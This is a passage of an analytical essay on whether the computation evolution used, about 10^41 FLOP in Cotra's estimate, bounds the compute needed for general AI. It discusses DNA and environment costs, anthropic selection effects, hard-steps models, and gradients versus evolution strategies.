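Energy use can help check the neuron counts. At the brain's efficiency, the 10^25 FLOP/s in Cotra's estimate would take 2 × 10^11 watts, about one part in 600,000 of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Animals could easily have used that much power. Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons at the Hodgkin–Huxley rate would take 2.4 × 10^17 watts, nearly twice all the sunlight Earth absorbs. Animals can't have performed that much computation at anything like the brain's efficiency, so the higher figures in Shulman and Bostrom's range only make sense as the computation needed for a detailed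 simulation.

### Genes, cells and atoms

Cotra acknowledged that counting only neurons might miss a lot of computation. The cells that preceded true neurons may have done some of it. For early animals with very few neurons, simulating their DNA might also take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She thought engineers could improve on evolution in fairly simple ways, which was a reason to lower the estimate. But she left it at 10^41, partly as what she called an "easy fudge" to make up for these omissions.

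In *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (2015), Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell estimated that all living things together contain about 5 × 10^37 base pairs, the paired letters of DNA. Cells transcribe DNA, copying it into RNA one letter at a time, at about 30 letters per second. If cells were transcribing all their DNA at once, they would copy about 10^39 letters per second, or about 5 × 10^55 letters over a billion years.

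Life can't come close to using this theoretical capacity. A cell uses roughly 10^-19 joules to add one letter to a strand of RNA, so adding 10^39 letters per second would take 10^20 watts, almost a thousand times the sunlight Earth absorbs. Even if all that sunlight had powered transcription for a billion years, cells could have copied only about 4 × 10^52 letters, and most sunlight doesn't power transcription. Copying a letter also isn't a floating-point operation. Still, the actual number of letters copied could easily be much larger than 10^41, so leaving out cells may matter more than any of Cotra's three inputs.

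The blog post *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that a true upper bound on evolution's computation has to include whole organisms and their surroundings, down to the molecules, because there is no good reason to single out neurons. Counting the brain's computation makes sense when a person learns, because learning changes the brain. Evolution changes DNA, and an animal's brain affects the next generation's DNA only by helping the animal survive and reproduce, which its heart and gut also do.

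The post's estimate starts with 10^28 atoms in a person and 10^10 people, then multiplies by a million to account for other life and the environment. At one operation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^60 FLOP. The post gives the total as 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt treat as a typing error because its factors multiply to 10^60.

Even 10^60 is far too low for a simulation of this kind, as the post partly concedes. Programs that simulate molecules usually advance about a femtosecond per step, so each simulated second takes 10^15 steps. At only one operation per atom per step, the total would be 10^75. This indicates how much computation a literal imitation would take, but it doesn't show that evolution needed this level of detail, since most atoms in a body could be in slightly different places without changing whether the animal lives or dies.

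### The cost of an environment

Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that we can't calculate what a neuron does without knowing what the animal sees, hears and touches, so even someone who wants to count only neurons has to simulate the world around the animal. Training the Go program AlphaGo required a computer to keep track of the board as well as run the network, and repeating evolution would require it to keep track of a world with food, predators and weather.

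Sempere doesn't claim to know how much this adds and suggests two very different comparisons. The computer game *Minecraft* needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. A supercomputer built to predict the weather runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and it simulates only the atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how many FLOP comparable hardware would perform over evolutionary time. The total is 5 × 10^27 for a *Minecraft* computer, 4 × 10^29 for a computer used for an older simulation of the atmosphere, and 6 × 10^32 for the faster weather computer. All three totals are negligible next to 10^41 FLOP.

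However, these comparisons count only one simulated world for all the animals. A computer running *Minecraft* can show its world to one player, while Cotra's estimate has 10^21 animals alive at once. Giving each animal its own *Minecraft* computer would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP, or 50 million times the evolution anchor. The computation needed for the environment therefore depends less on which game or weather model we pick than on how much of the world the animals can share and how finely a computer has to simulate what each one senses.

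In a more encouraging intermediate case, the computer uses as much computation for the environment as for the neurons, which would only double the total. The environment then gets 10^25 FLOP/s, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for each of the 5 × 10^14 square metres of Earth's surface. That is enough for about four *Minecraft* computers on every 10-metre square, which could support a fairly detailed world for large animals. But if the computer has to calculate separately what each of the 10^21 worms touches and smells, it has only 10^4 FLOP/s for each worm.

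Sempere proposed finding the least detailed world in which natural selection could produce intelligent life, then calculating how much computation it would take to simulate. Ahuja and Schmidt tried this and gave up after about 20 hours. They couldn't find a principled way to decide what to leave out. Simulating only what human senses can detect would omit the microorganisms that shaped human evolution, and a smaller planet would have fewer habitats and fewer mutations. They also realised that the exercise undermined the purpose of the anchor. Evolution is an attractive anchor because it actually happened, whereas the least detailed adequate world is speculative.

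Shulman and Bostrom addressed the problem ten years before Sempere raised it. They grant that evolution didn't have to compute its physically realistic world, and that copying that world exactly would be impossible. Letting simulated animals control robots in the real world wouldn't help much, because the robots would run at normal speed and the search might take millions of years. But they doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one most like nature. A designer could use games or mathematical proofs to select directly for abstract reasoning and problem-solving, rather than for fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. Such a test might also need far fewer operations than simulating an animal's brain for its whole life, so it could reduce the computation needed for neurons too.

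This is a good reply to someone who thinks that artificial evolution must include a copy of Earth. It is less helpful to someone who uses evolution's computation as an upper limit, as Sempere did. Evolution shows that a certain amount of neural computation was enough in a world full of other evolving creatures, but the same amount might not be enough in an artificial world that takes little computation to simulate, where selection might produce animals that are very good at a few games. The artificial world could also work much better than nature, but evidence for that has to come from experience with artificial searches.

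The table lists the main estimates. All of them are for Earth alone and leave out any planets where life evolved without becoming intelligent.

| Estimate | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, upper bound | Energy reaching Earth, converted at a person's efficiency after large reductions | 1.79 × 10^40 FLOP |
| Cotra | Nervous systems of 10^21 nematode-sized animals | 10^41 FLOP |
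| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected and converted to a total | Simulation of 10^25 neurons for a billion years | 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP |
| Erdil | Computation that Earth's energy could support, after rough reductions | 10^45 FLOP |
| Cotra's animals with a *Minecraft* computer each | A separate simple environment for every animal | 5 × 10^48 FLOP |
| Landenmark and colleagues, extended to a billion years | Transcription of all DNA at once, which is physically impossible | 5 × 10^55 letters copied |
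| *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, corrected | Every atom in organisms and their surroundings, at one operation per second | 10^60 FLOP |

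## What evolution's success shows about the difficulty of the problem

These totals describe a search that succeeded at least once. Philosophers and AI researchers have used that success as evidence that people can build an intelligent machine, since evolution produced intelligence without any understanding. This inference depends on the assumptions that evolution wasn't extraordinarily lucky and that engineers can do at least as well.

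### The argument, premise by premise

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a short form of the argument:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So, unless something stops them, people will produce human-level AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and the possible obstacles are disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. Chalmers accepts the "if" premise because evolution had no intelligence or foresight, whereas people have both and so should be able to produce intelligence much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier compared building intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects achieved long before people did.

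A critic could reply that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers responds by restating one premise as the claim that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Such a critic must now reject this premise instead of the premise that people could do the same. This makes the argument's structure clearer, but it doesn't settle how much luck evolution needed.

Shulman and Bostrom split the argument into two versions. Both rely on the inference that because human intelligence evolved, it was "non-hard" for evolution to produce, meaning roughly that it didn't take extraordinary luck.

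According to the argument from problem difficulty, if evolution could produce intelligence without such luck, engineers won't find it extremely difficult and will probably do it before too long. This requires no assumption about their method or how much computation they need. The argument depends mostly on the step from evolution to engineers, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that the evidence for engineers' ability has to come from somewhere else. They add that anyone optimistic enough to think engineers could solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution wouldn't need the argument.

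In the argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers run artificial evolution on fast computers, so the argument depends on how much computation they have. With the corrected range for Shulman and Bostrom's estimate, finishing in a year would take a machine 10^18 to 10^28 times as fast as the best supercomputer of 2012. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. They doubted that this version of the argument could succeed and turned instead to the argument from problem difficulty.

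### Why success alone shows so little

Every civilisation that looks into its own past finds that evolution succeeded in producing intelligence. This would be true if small improvements led all the way from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence on most planets with life, and also if there were no such path and only one planet in 10^1000 got there. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only worlds containing observers are ever observed.

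*Observer selection effects* lists coincidences that human existence may have depended on, such as an unusually stable star, a moon that steadies the planet and a giant neighbouring planet that deflects comets. Every intelligent species would have coincidences like these in its history, whether intelligent species are common or rare.

The effect matters for how much compute a search would need because Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP is for one planet. If only one suitable planet in a million produces intelligence, someone rerunning evolution should expect to need a million attempts, or 10^47 FLOP.

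However, only the luck that a developer has to reproduce should count. If the one-in-a-million event was the origin of life or the formation of the moon, a developer who starts with simulated neurons can skip it. Cotra's total also starts with the first neurons, so multiplying it by a million makes sense only if evolution had one-in-a-million luck in producing neurons or in what came after them.

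Running one simulation for longer may also work better than starting a million new ones. Shulman and Bostrom note that if intelligence requires n unlikely steps in a fixed order, the chance of completing them all in time t grows as t^n, as long as that chance is small. Suppose six equally hard steps give a planet a one-in-a-million chance. A single simulation that runs 20 times as long as Earth's history then has about a 60% chance of success. With the same number of animals alive throughout, it takes only about 2 × 10^42 FLOP. But if there is only one hard step, running longer has no advantage over starting more simulations. Running longer also doesn't help if a poor design for a nervous system spreads first and keeps better ones from evolving.

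### Reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a separate numbered room. You know all this, and you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

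Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of a group of observers, called the reference class. If the reference class is everyone God created, your chance of being in one of the first ten rooms is 100% after heads and 1% after tails. If you find yourself in one of those rooms, heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Before you see your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

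| | Chance of heads before you see the room number | Chance of heads after you see it |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Suppose you think two hypotheses are equally likely: intelligence evolves on every suitable planet, or on only one in a million. Under SSA, with all evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, your existence doesn't change these odds, because every member of the class finds that evolution succeeded, whichever hypothesis is true. Under SIA, the first hypothesis becomes a million times as likely as the second, because it predicts a million times as many civilisations. If the second hypothesis were one planet in 10^1000, the first would become 10^1000 times as likely, which would outweigh any evidence a biologist could find.

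Applying SIA is less simple once you count only the observers who see what we see. Humans appeared late in Earth's history and see no sign of aliens. If intelligence evolved quickly almost everywhere, fewer civilisations would appear this late, and an older one might have settled Earth first. After accounting for this and other complications, Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under SIA, intelligence can't be extremely hard to evolve but could still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. A success rate of one in a million is therefore still possible under SIA.

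Both assumptions have awkward consequences. If you start out giving any chance to the idea that there are infinitely many observers like you, SIA makes you certain of it. SSA's answers depend on the choice of reference class. If the class contains only people who find themselves in the first ten rooms, learning your room number gives you no evidence about the coin. Nobody has settled which approach is right, so evidence that doesn't depend on SIA would be useful.

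### Intelligence outside the human line

Under SSA, evolution's record is still evidence about how easily a trait evolves, if observers could exist without that trait. For example, suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers like us. Observers don't need echolocation to exist, so finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

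Intelligence in distant relatives of humans is evidence of this kind. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny worm-like animal with a primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they can use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift out a bucket of food. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and have some sense of number.

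If getting from the worm to a tool-user took one-in-a-million luck, we would expect to find tool-users only in our own line. The evidence is weaker for the origin of neurons, because the common ancestor already had them. That ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. For example, eyes have evolved in many lines, but they all use proteins called opsins, which the last common ancestor of animals with eyes had.

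Another difficulty is that an octopus or a crow may think in a way that can't be extended to human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to chess programs, which beat people at chess but can't easily be adapted to anything else.

There is also no second example of human-level intelligence. This may not mean much, because the first species to reach this level may usually prevent a second. Humans have taken over the role of dominant tool-user and caused many extinctions, including those of all other hominids. Convergent evolution therefore suggests that getting from the first nervous systems to animals like crows probably did not require extreme luck, but it leaves open whether getting from there to human intelligence did.

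### What the dates show

Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago, and the sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years, so intelligence appeared about four fifths of the way through the available time. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from this timing that intelligence rarely evolves. He saw no reason to expect the typical time for intelligence to evolve to be close to the time a planet stays habitable, so it is probably much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, intelligence should have appeared on Earth long ago. It is therefore probably much longer, which would mean Earth was lucky to produce intelligence in the time available.

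The economist Robin Hanson developed the argument with an example about locks. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so almost all attempts fail. In the rare successes, the two easy locks take about as long as usual, but the other three take about the same time as each other, because anyone who spent much longer on one of them ran out of time. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would take only about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a successful attempt. The time left at the end is also similar to the time spent on each hard lock.

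Evolution may also have had hard steps, each of which takes longer on average than Earth stays habitable. If there are n hard steps, a planet that completes them all has a 0.8^n chance of doing so in the first 80% of its habitable period. This chance is 21% for seven steps, as Hanson found, about 1% for twenty and about 2 × 10^-10 for a hundred. Earth's history therefore probably contains only a few hard steps.

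The dates provide almost no evidence of how hard each step was. Seven steps that each typically take ten times Earth's habitable period would have nearly the same dates as seven that each take 10^100 times as long.

The model is more useful for recent history. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If there were seven hard steps, the chance that the last two both fell in this period is under 1%. Even one hard step would be surprising if it could start only from an ape, because a hard step would usually take hundreds of millions of years.

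In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life Is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) applied similar reasoning to several transitions, including the origin of life, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They found that the expected times for these transitions probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude, which would make intelligent life exceptionally rare. Much of this result comes from their starting assumption that the expected times could fall anywhere in a very wide range. The dates of the transitions are evidence against easy transitions but can't distinguish hard ones from extremely hard ones, so the extremely hard ones keep most of the probability they were given at the start. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that narrower starting assumptions, or another explanation for the long delays, could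 reverse their conclusion.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Reassessment of the "Hard-Steps" Model for the Evolution of Intelligent Life* that there may have been no hard steps, because Earth's surface was unsuitable for complex life until conditions such as the oxygen level changed. Transitions that seem to have happened only once may have happened several times, with the other lines now extinct, or the first success may have prevented later ones.

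This weakens the inference from late arrival to rarity, but it doesn't show that intelligence is common. Suitable conditions might themselves be rare, and observers would find them on their own planet either way. If Mills and colleagues are right, that would still be good news for engineers, because evolution wasn't searching for intelligent designs while life waited for oxygen, and AI development can skip that wait.

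Convergence and timing together make it unlikely that evolution needed a long series of lucky steps after the first nervous systems. But one or two such steps remain possible, so a rerun that reliably produced intelligence could still take far more than 10^41 FLOP.

### From evolution's cost to an engineer's

Cotra was about 90% confident that the evolution anchor or something cheaper would be enough, mostly because of the cheaper anchors, whose weights appear in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*:

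| Basis of the estimate | Training computation, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human childhood | 10^24 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after hours | 10^33 | 30% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after years | 10^36 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than evolution | above 10^41 | 10% |

So the forecast puts 80% of its weight on routes that need at most 1/100,000 of the computation evolution used. It includes evolution mainly as a fallback, in case none of those routes works.

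The last row must cover every way 10^41 could be too low, including luck after the first neurons appeared and the computation needed to simulate an environment. On the biological evidence alone, the 25% that Cotra also considered defensible seems more reasonable than 10%.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky instead objected that engineers will use computation so differently from evolution that the amount evolution used is no guide to the amount they will need. Yudkowsky notes that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes from this that human-level AI will arrive once people can supply a computer with 20 watts. Yudkowsky thinks computation seems a better basis for comparison than energy only because people know less about how brains and future AI systems use computation.

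Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point with an imaginary Victorian scientist who wants to predict space travel. The scientist notices that the moon travels through space, and so expects people to do the same once they can build ships as big as the moon.

Yudkowsky argues that the computation needed depends on how much people know about building minds, which we can't learn from biology. His example is Cotra's assumption that better methods halve the computation needed every two or three years. Applied to the past, the assumption seems to imply that someone with only the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo by using 8 to 16 times as much computation. Yudkowsky treats this as absurd, because so much depended on ideas that people didn't yet have.

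Yudkowsky also recalls someone estimating, in about 2006, that evolution had used about 10^43 operations. As a forecast of the computation AI would need, this was predictably too high, because evolution worked without any knowledge of how to design a mind, while people's knowledge would only grow.

Karnofsky accepts much of this in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Karnofsky agrees that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI by the blind trial and error that the anchors describe, and uses the figures only to set rough limits. Cotra's projections imply that by 2100 people could afford as much computation as all animals in history performed. Karnofsky would therefore be significantly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then, and puts the chance of its arrival at about two in three. One reason the figure isn't higher is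 that, besides computation, developers need a way to give a system an enormous number of tries at the tasks that matter.

The two positions are closer than they look. If the amount of computation evolution used is predictably too high as a forecast of what AI development will need, that is a reason to accept it as an upper limit. Yudkowsky's objection to using it as a forecast is right, because the figure doesn't show which more efficient method engineers will find, or when. But finding a method that needs less computation wouldn't undermine the upper limit.

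The amount of computation evolution used is an upper limit for engineers only if they could repeat its search with that much computation. Energy use has a similar problem. The brain proves that intelligence can run on 20 watts, but the first human-level AI may still need more, because nobody knows how to build a brain.

Evolution's method is easier to copy than a brain, because any programmer can write a program that performs cumulative selection. The difficult part is building a world in which selection favours general intelligence, and nobody has shown that 10^41 FLOP is enough to run one. The limit is therefore conditional. If 10^41 FLOP is enough for such a world, and if evolution wasn't very lucky after the first neurons, then something like that much computation should be enough to develop general intelligence, even for engineers who don't understand how it works.

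## How an engineer can make the search cheaper

The evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP is the compute needed for a search as wasteful as evolution. Engineers can leave out work that contributed nothing to intelligence and use information that natural selection does not. They can also stop the automatic search early, once it finds a system that can learn the rest.

### Evolution's avoidable waste

Most natural selection has little to do with intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of immune systems and parasites, which evolve constantly just to keep up with each other. Dangerous environments also weaken selection for intelligence, because animals that die young have little time to benefit from learning.

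An engineer can select for intelligence alone. Suppose differences in intelligence account for 1% of the variance in how many offspring an animal leaves. The correlation between the two is then 0.1, so choosing the same number of parents by intelligence alone would raise average intelligence about ten times as fast as natural selection does.

It is hard to know which traits are irrelevant to intelligence. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* describes an experiment by the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who evolved programs to steer simulated robots through a maze. When they selected the robots that got closest to the exit, only 3 of 40 runs produced a robot that reached it. When they ignored the exit and selected robots for behaving differently from the others, 39 of 40 runs succeeded. The first method favoured robots that drove towards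 the exit and got stuck behind a wall. Stanley thinks intelligence may have evolved by a similarly indirect route. Our flatworm ancestors had bodies with matching left and right sides, which nobody would have recognised as a step towards intelligence. A search that selects only for reasoning could miss such steps.

Natural selection is also noisy, because a well-designed animal can still die of bad luck. In the standard model of population genetics, a new mutation that raises the expected number of offspring by 1% has only about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population, so it has to arise about 50 times, on average, before it does. An engineer who could measure the advantage would keep the mutation the first time it arose.

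Measuring a small advantage also takes computation, but engineers can reduce the amount by testing programs under identical conditions. Evolution can't do this, because no two animals live the same life. Suppose one program answers 50% of yes-or-no questions correctly and another answers 50.5%. If they get different questions, each must answer about 80,000 before the difference between their scores is twice its standard error. If they get the same questions and disagree on only 2% of them, about 3,200 questions are enough.

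Cotra adds that natural populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Their size depends on how many animals a habitat can support, not on saving computation. But smaller populations produce fewer mutations, so the saving depends on how much the extra animals contributed to the search. Under Kimura's limit of one bit per generation, cutting a population from a million to 10,000 means each bit takes a hundredth of the computation. Under the limit proved by Hledík and colleagues, the possible information gain per generation shrinks along with the population, so the cut may not save any computation per bit.

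Evolution also keeps repeating mutations that have always been lethal. A computer can avoid such repetition by keeping a record of the programs it has tested. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) evolved small programs that learn from data. The system ran each new program on a few examples and stored the results as a fingerprint. If the fingerprint matched an earlier program's, the system reused the old score. This made the search four times faster, and cutting short the tests of unpromising programs made it about five times faster again, for a combined saving of a little over one order of magnitude.

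A more efficient search would also detect when different mutations have similar effects. If several changes to one part of a design have made it worse, the next probably will too. A designer can also notice when a population is stuck and encourage more exploration or set gradually harder tests.

Nobody has a good estimate of how much computation an engineer could save in total. Shulman and Bostrom's "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" would reduce Cotra's 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 could perform 10^16 FLOP in one second. We also can't multiply the individual savings together, because they overlap. For example, a clean test of reasoning removes both the effect of parasites and much of the effect of luck.

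AI systems have acquired some skills with far less computation than evolution used. Cotra's example is AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for playing the video game *StarCraft II*, which took about 10^23 FLOP to train. If all animals together perform 10^25 FLOP/s, the rate Cotra uses, evolution used that much computation every hundredth of a second. But AlphaStar learned only one game, and people designed its network. Its developers also had a far better way of choosing the next candidate than random mutation.

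### What a gradient adds

The gradient of a network's error is a list with one number for each weight. Each number measures how quickly the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Backpropagation, the usual way to calculate the gradient, runs the network once and then works backwards from the error to the weights.

A tiny network might multiply its input by a first weight, 3, and the result by a second weight, 0.5. An input of 2 becomes 6 and then 3. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is 4.

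1. Start from the output. Raising it slightly lowers the squared error by four times as much.
2. The second weight multiplies 6, so raising it by 0.01 raises the output by 0.06 and lowers the error by about 0.24.
3. The first weight multiplies 2, so raising it by 0.01 raises the middle value by 0.02 and the output by 0.01. This lowers the error by about 0.04.

Steps 2 and 3 both use the factor of four from step 1, which the computer has to work out only once. In a large network, huge numbers of weights share intermediate results this way. Nesterov (2011) explains in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* that if a program computes a score by a series of smooth operations, another program can compute the entire gradient with at most four times as much computation. This limit is the same for two weights or a trillion.

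A search that uses only scores has to do much more work to get the same information about the gradient. With d weights, changing one weight at a time takes d extra evaluations. The search could instead change all the weights at once in a random direction and measure how much the score changes. The slope in that direction, multiplied by the direction, equals the gradient on average. But a single random direction captures only about 1/d of the gradient's squared length, so each estimate is mostly noise.

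In the published version of the same paper, Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017) proved that random-direction methods usually need at most d times as many steps as methods that use gradients. In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) studied the case where each score is noisy but the searcher can test two candidates under the same conditions. After k steps, the error is proportional to 1/√k with gradients and to √d/√k with pairs of scores, so pairs of scores take d times as many steps to reach the same accuracy. They also proved that, in the worst case, no method that relies on such scores can do much better.

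Training Pythia 31M, the small language model whose density Scherlis and Belrose estimated, took about 143,000 gradient steps and 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP. In the worst case, a search that uses only scores multiplies the number of steps by the number of weights, 3.1 × 10^7, which gives about 4.4 × 10^12 steps. Each of these steps runs the network twice, while a gradient step takes about as much compute as three runs, so the total is 5.6 × 10^19 × 3.1 × 10^7 × 2/3, or about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

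| Search for Pythia 31M's weights | FLOP | Time at 10^16 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 5.6 × 10^19 | 1.5 hours |
| Scores only, with the worst-case factor | 1.2 × 10^27 | 3,700 years |
| Blind draws, at the estimated density | about 10^(360,000,012) | about 10^(359,999,989) years |

Scores shorten the search by about 360 million orders of magnitude compared with blind draws. They do this by letting the search build on small improvements, which evolution could do too, and this accounts for nearly all of the saving. Gradients shorten the search by about seven more orders of magnitude, which is the difference between a calculation that takes millennia and one that takes an afternoon.

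The middle row is only a rough guide, because the theorems are about convex problems. These are shaped like a bowl, so every downhill path leads to the lowest level, whereas a neural network's error has a much more complicated shape. It is also hard to say how much gradients would have helped evolution. Since the genome has 3 × 10^9 letters, they might have shortened the search by up to nine orders of magnitude. But many of the letters hardly matter, and gradients are most useful for making small adjustments, while a DNA letter can only be swapped for another.

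Gradients also have practical limits. Nesterov points out that computing one can take too much memory, because the computer has to store all the intermediate results, and that some software returns only a score. A test that marks answers right or wrong gives no useful gradient either, because a tiny change to the weights usually leaves every answer the same. Developers of language models avoid this problem in pretraining by scoring the probability that the model gives to the next token, which changes smoothly with the weights. This gives them a gradient for predicting text, which is only a substitute for the abilities they want.

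### Why evolution strategies beat the worst case

Evolution strategies (ES) are a family of search methods that need only scores. In the version that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used on language models, each generation has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the model and add random noise to every weight in each copy.
2. Run each copy on the task and score its answers.
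3. Rescale the scores so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.
4. Multiply each copy's noise by its score, average the results and add a small multiple of this average to the original weights.

The model moves towards the changes that worked and away from the ones that didn't. Every copy contributes, including the worst, whereas Dawkins's program kept one string and threw the others away. The method also works on tests with right and wrong answers, where a single copy's score may jump, because the average score of many noisy copies changes smoothly as their starting point moves.

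According to Qiu and colleagues, Salimans and colleagues were the first to use ES on deep neural networks, in 2017. Their results were comparable to those of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the successful ones more likely. For years, researchers used ES only on networks with at most a few million weights, often with 10,000 or more copies per generation. They generally assumed that ES could not handle billions of weights.

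Qiu and colleagues found that 30 copies were enough for models with billions of weights. They trained models on the number game Countdown and compared ES with two standard reinforcement learning methods. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning result | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
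| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

At 30 scores per generation, collecting even one score for each of 3 billion weights would take 100 million generations. No training run lasts anywhere near that long, so the worst-case factor can't apply here.

The likely reason is that few of the possible changes matter. Suppose a model has 3 billion weights, but its score depends on only 1,000 independent directions of change. Noise in the other directions doesn't affect the score, so the search behaves as it would in a model with 1,000 weights, and the penalty for not having gradients is a factor of about 1,000 instead of 3 billion. Pretraining probably helps create this situation, because a pretrained model already has many of the abilities it needs and has many improved variants nearby, as Gan and Isola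 found. This explanation fits the results, but the Countdown scores don't prove it.

ES also takes less memory, since it doesn't run backpropagation or store the intermediate results for it. The copies can run on separate machines that exchange very little data, because a machine can regenerate billions of noise values from a single starting number.

Reinforcement learning also has more trouble with long tasks. If a model gets a score only after hundreds of steps, it's unclear which steps contributed to the score. ES doesn't need to separate the steps, because it changes the weights once and scores the whole attempt. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Vemula and colleagues, in which the difficulty of exploring by varying actions grows with the fourth power of the task's length, so a task twice as long is 16 times as hard. The difficulty of exploring by varying weights doesn't grow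 with length in this way, but it grows with the square of the number of weights.

These results don't show that ES is better than gradients when a smooth error is available. The reinforcement learning methods used backpropagation, but like ES, they had only a score for each whole answer, so they had to estimate which changes would improve the score. The comparison seems fair to reinforcement learning, because Qiu and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each model but used the same settings for every ES run.

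Evolution strategies (ES) are most useful when the goal is hard to express as an error on each example. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses ES to train models to recognize what they know. The score depends on how a model's answer to a question relates to its separate answer about whether it knows, so it is awkward to use in ordinary training on one example at a time.

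All of these language models had already been pretrained with gradients. ES can therefore finish a search with little compute, but these experiments don't show that it could do the compute-intensive pretraining.

### Searching for a learner

Evolution only had to find animals that could learn, because the animals learned the rest of what they knew during their lives. An engineer who also divides the work between search and learning has much less to search for.

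The human genome takes up about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, while the brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Storing the strength of every synapse, even at one byte each, would take at least 100,000 times as much space as the genome. The genome must therefore specify the brain mostly through general rules, for example that one type of neuron grows towards another and that connections strengthen under certain conditions. Each rule can shape billions of connections, much as a short training program sets all of a language model's weights.

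Cotra's genome anchor is an estimate of how much computation this could save. Cotra assumes that a transformative model has about as many adjustable parameters as the genome has bytes, but performs 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience, ten times Cotra's estimate for the brain. Cotra also assumes that a candidate needs about five years of experience before anyone can tell how well it learns. Five years is 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, so one test takes 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. One test for each of the 7.5 × 10^8 parameters would take about 1.2 × 10^33 FLOP. Cotra's full assumptions about data give a median of about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which already allows for the model being less efficient than the brain.

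Training a brain-sized network directly, with feedback after a similarly long time, takes about 10^38 FLOP by Cotra's median estimate. (Astral Codex Ten's summary gives 10^36.) By Cotra's figures, using a description as compact as the genome therefore reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 30,000.

Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design such a compact system. Ordinary networks perform between 1 and 100 operations per weight each time they run, while this one would perform millions. Its designers would need to know how to turn a short description into a useful brain, which is much closer to understanding intelligence than to training an ordinary network. Cotra also reasoned that if such systems were easy to design, researchers would already have built them to save computation. Even with a suitable design, nobody knew whether a gradient-based search would be effective.

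Large language models have since become good at learning new tasks from a few examples. But the largest have over a thousand times as many weights as the genome has bytes, so they are better evidence that training can produce a learner than that a learner can have a short description.

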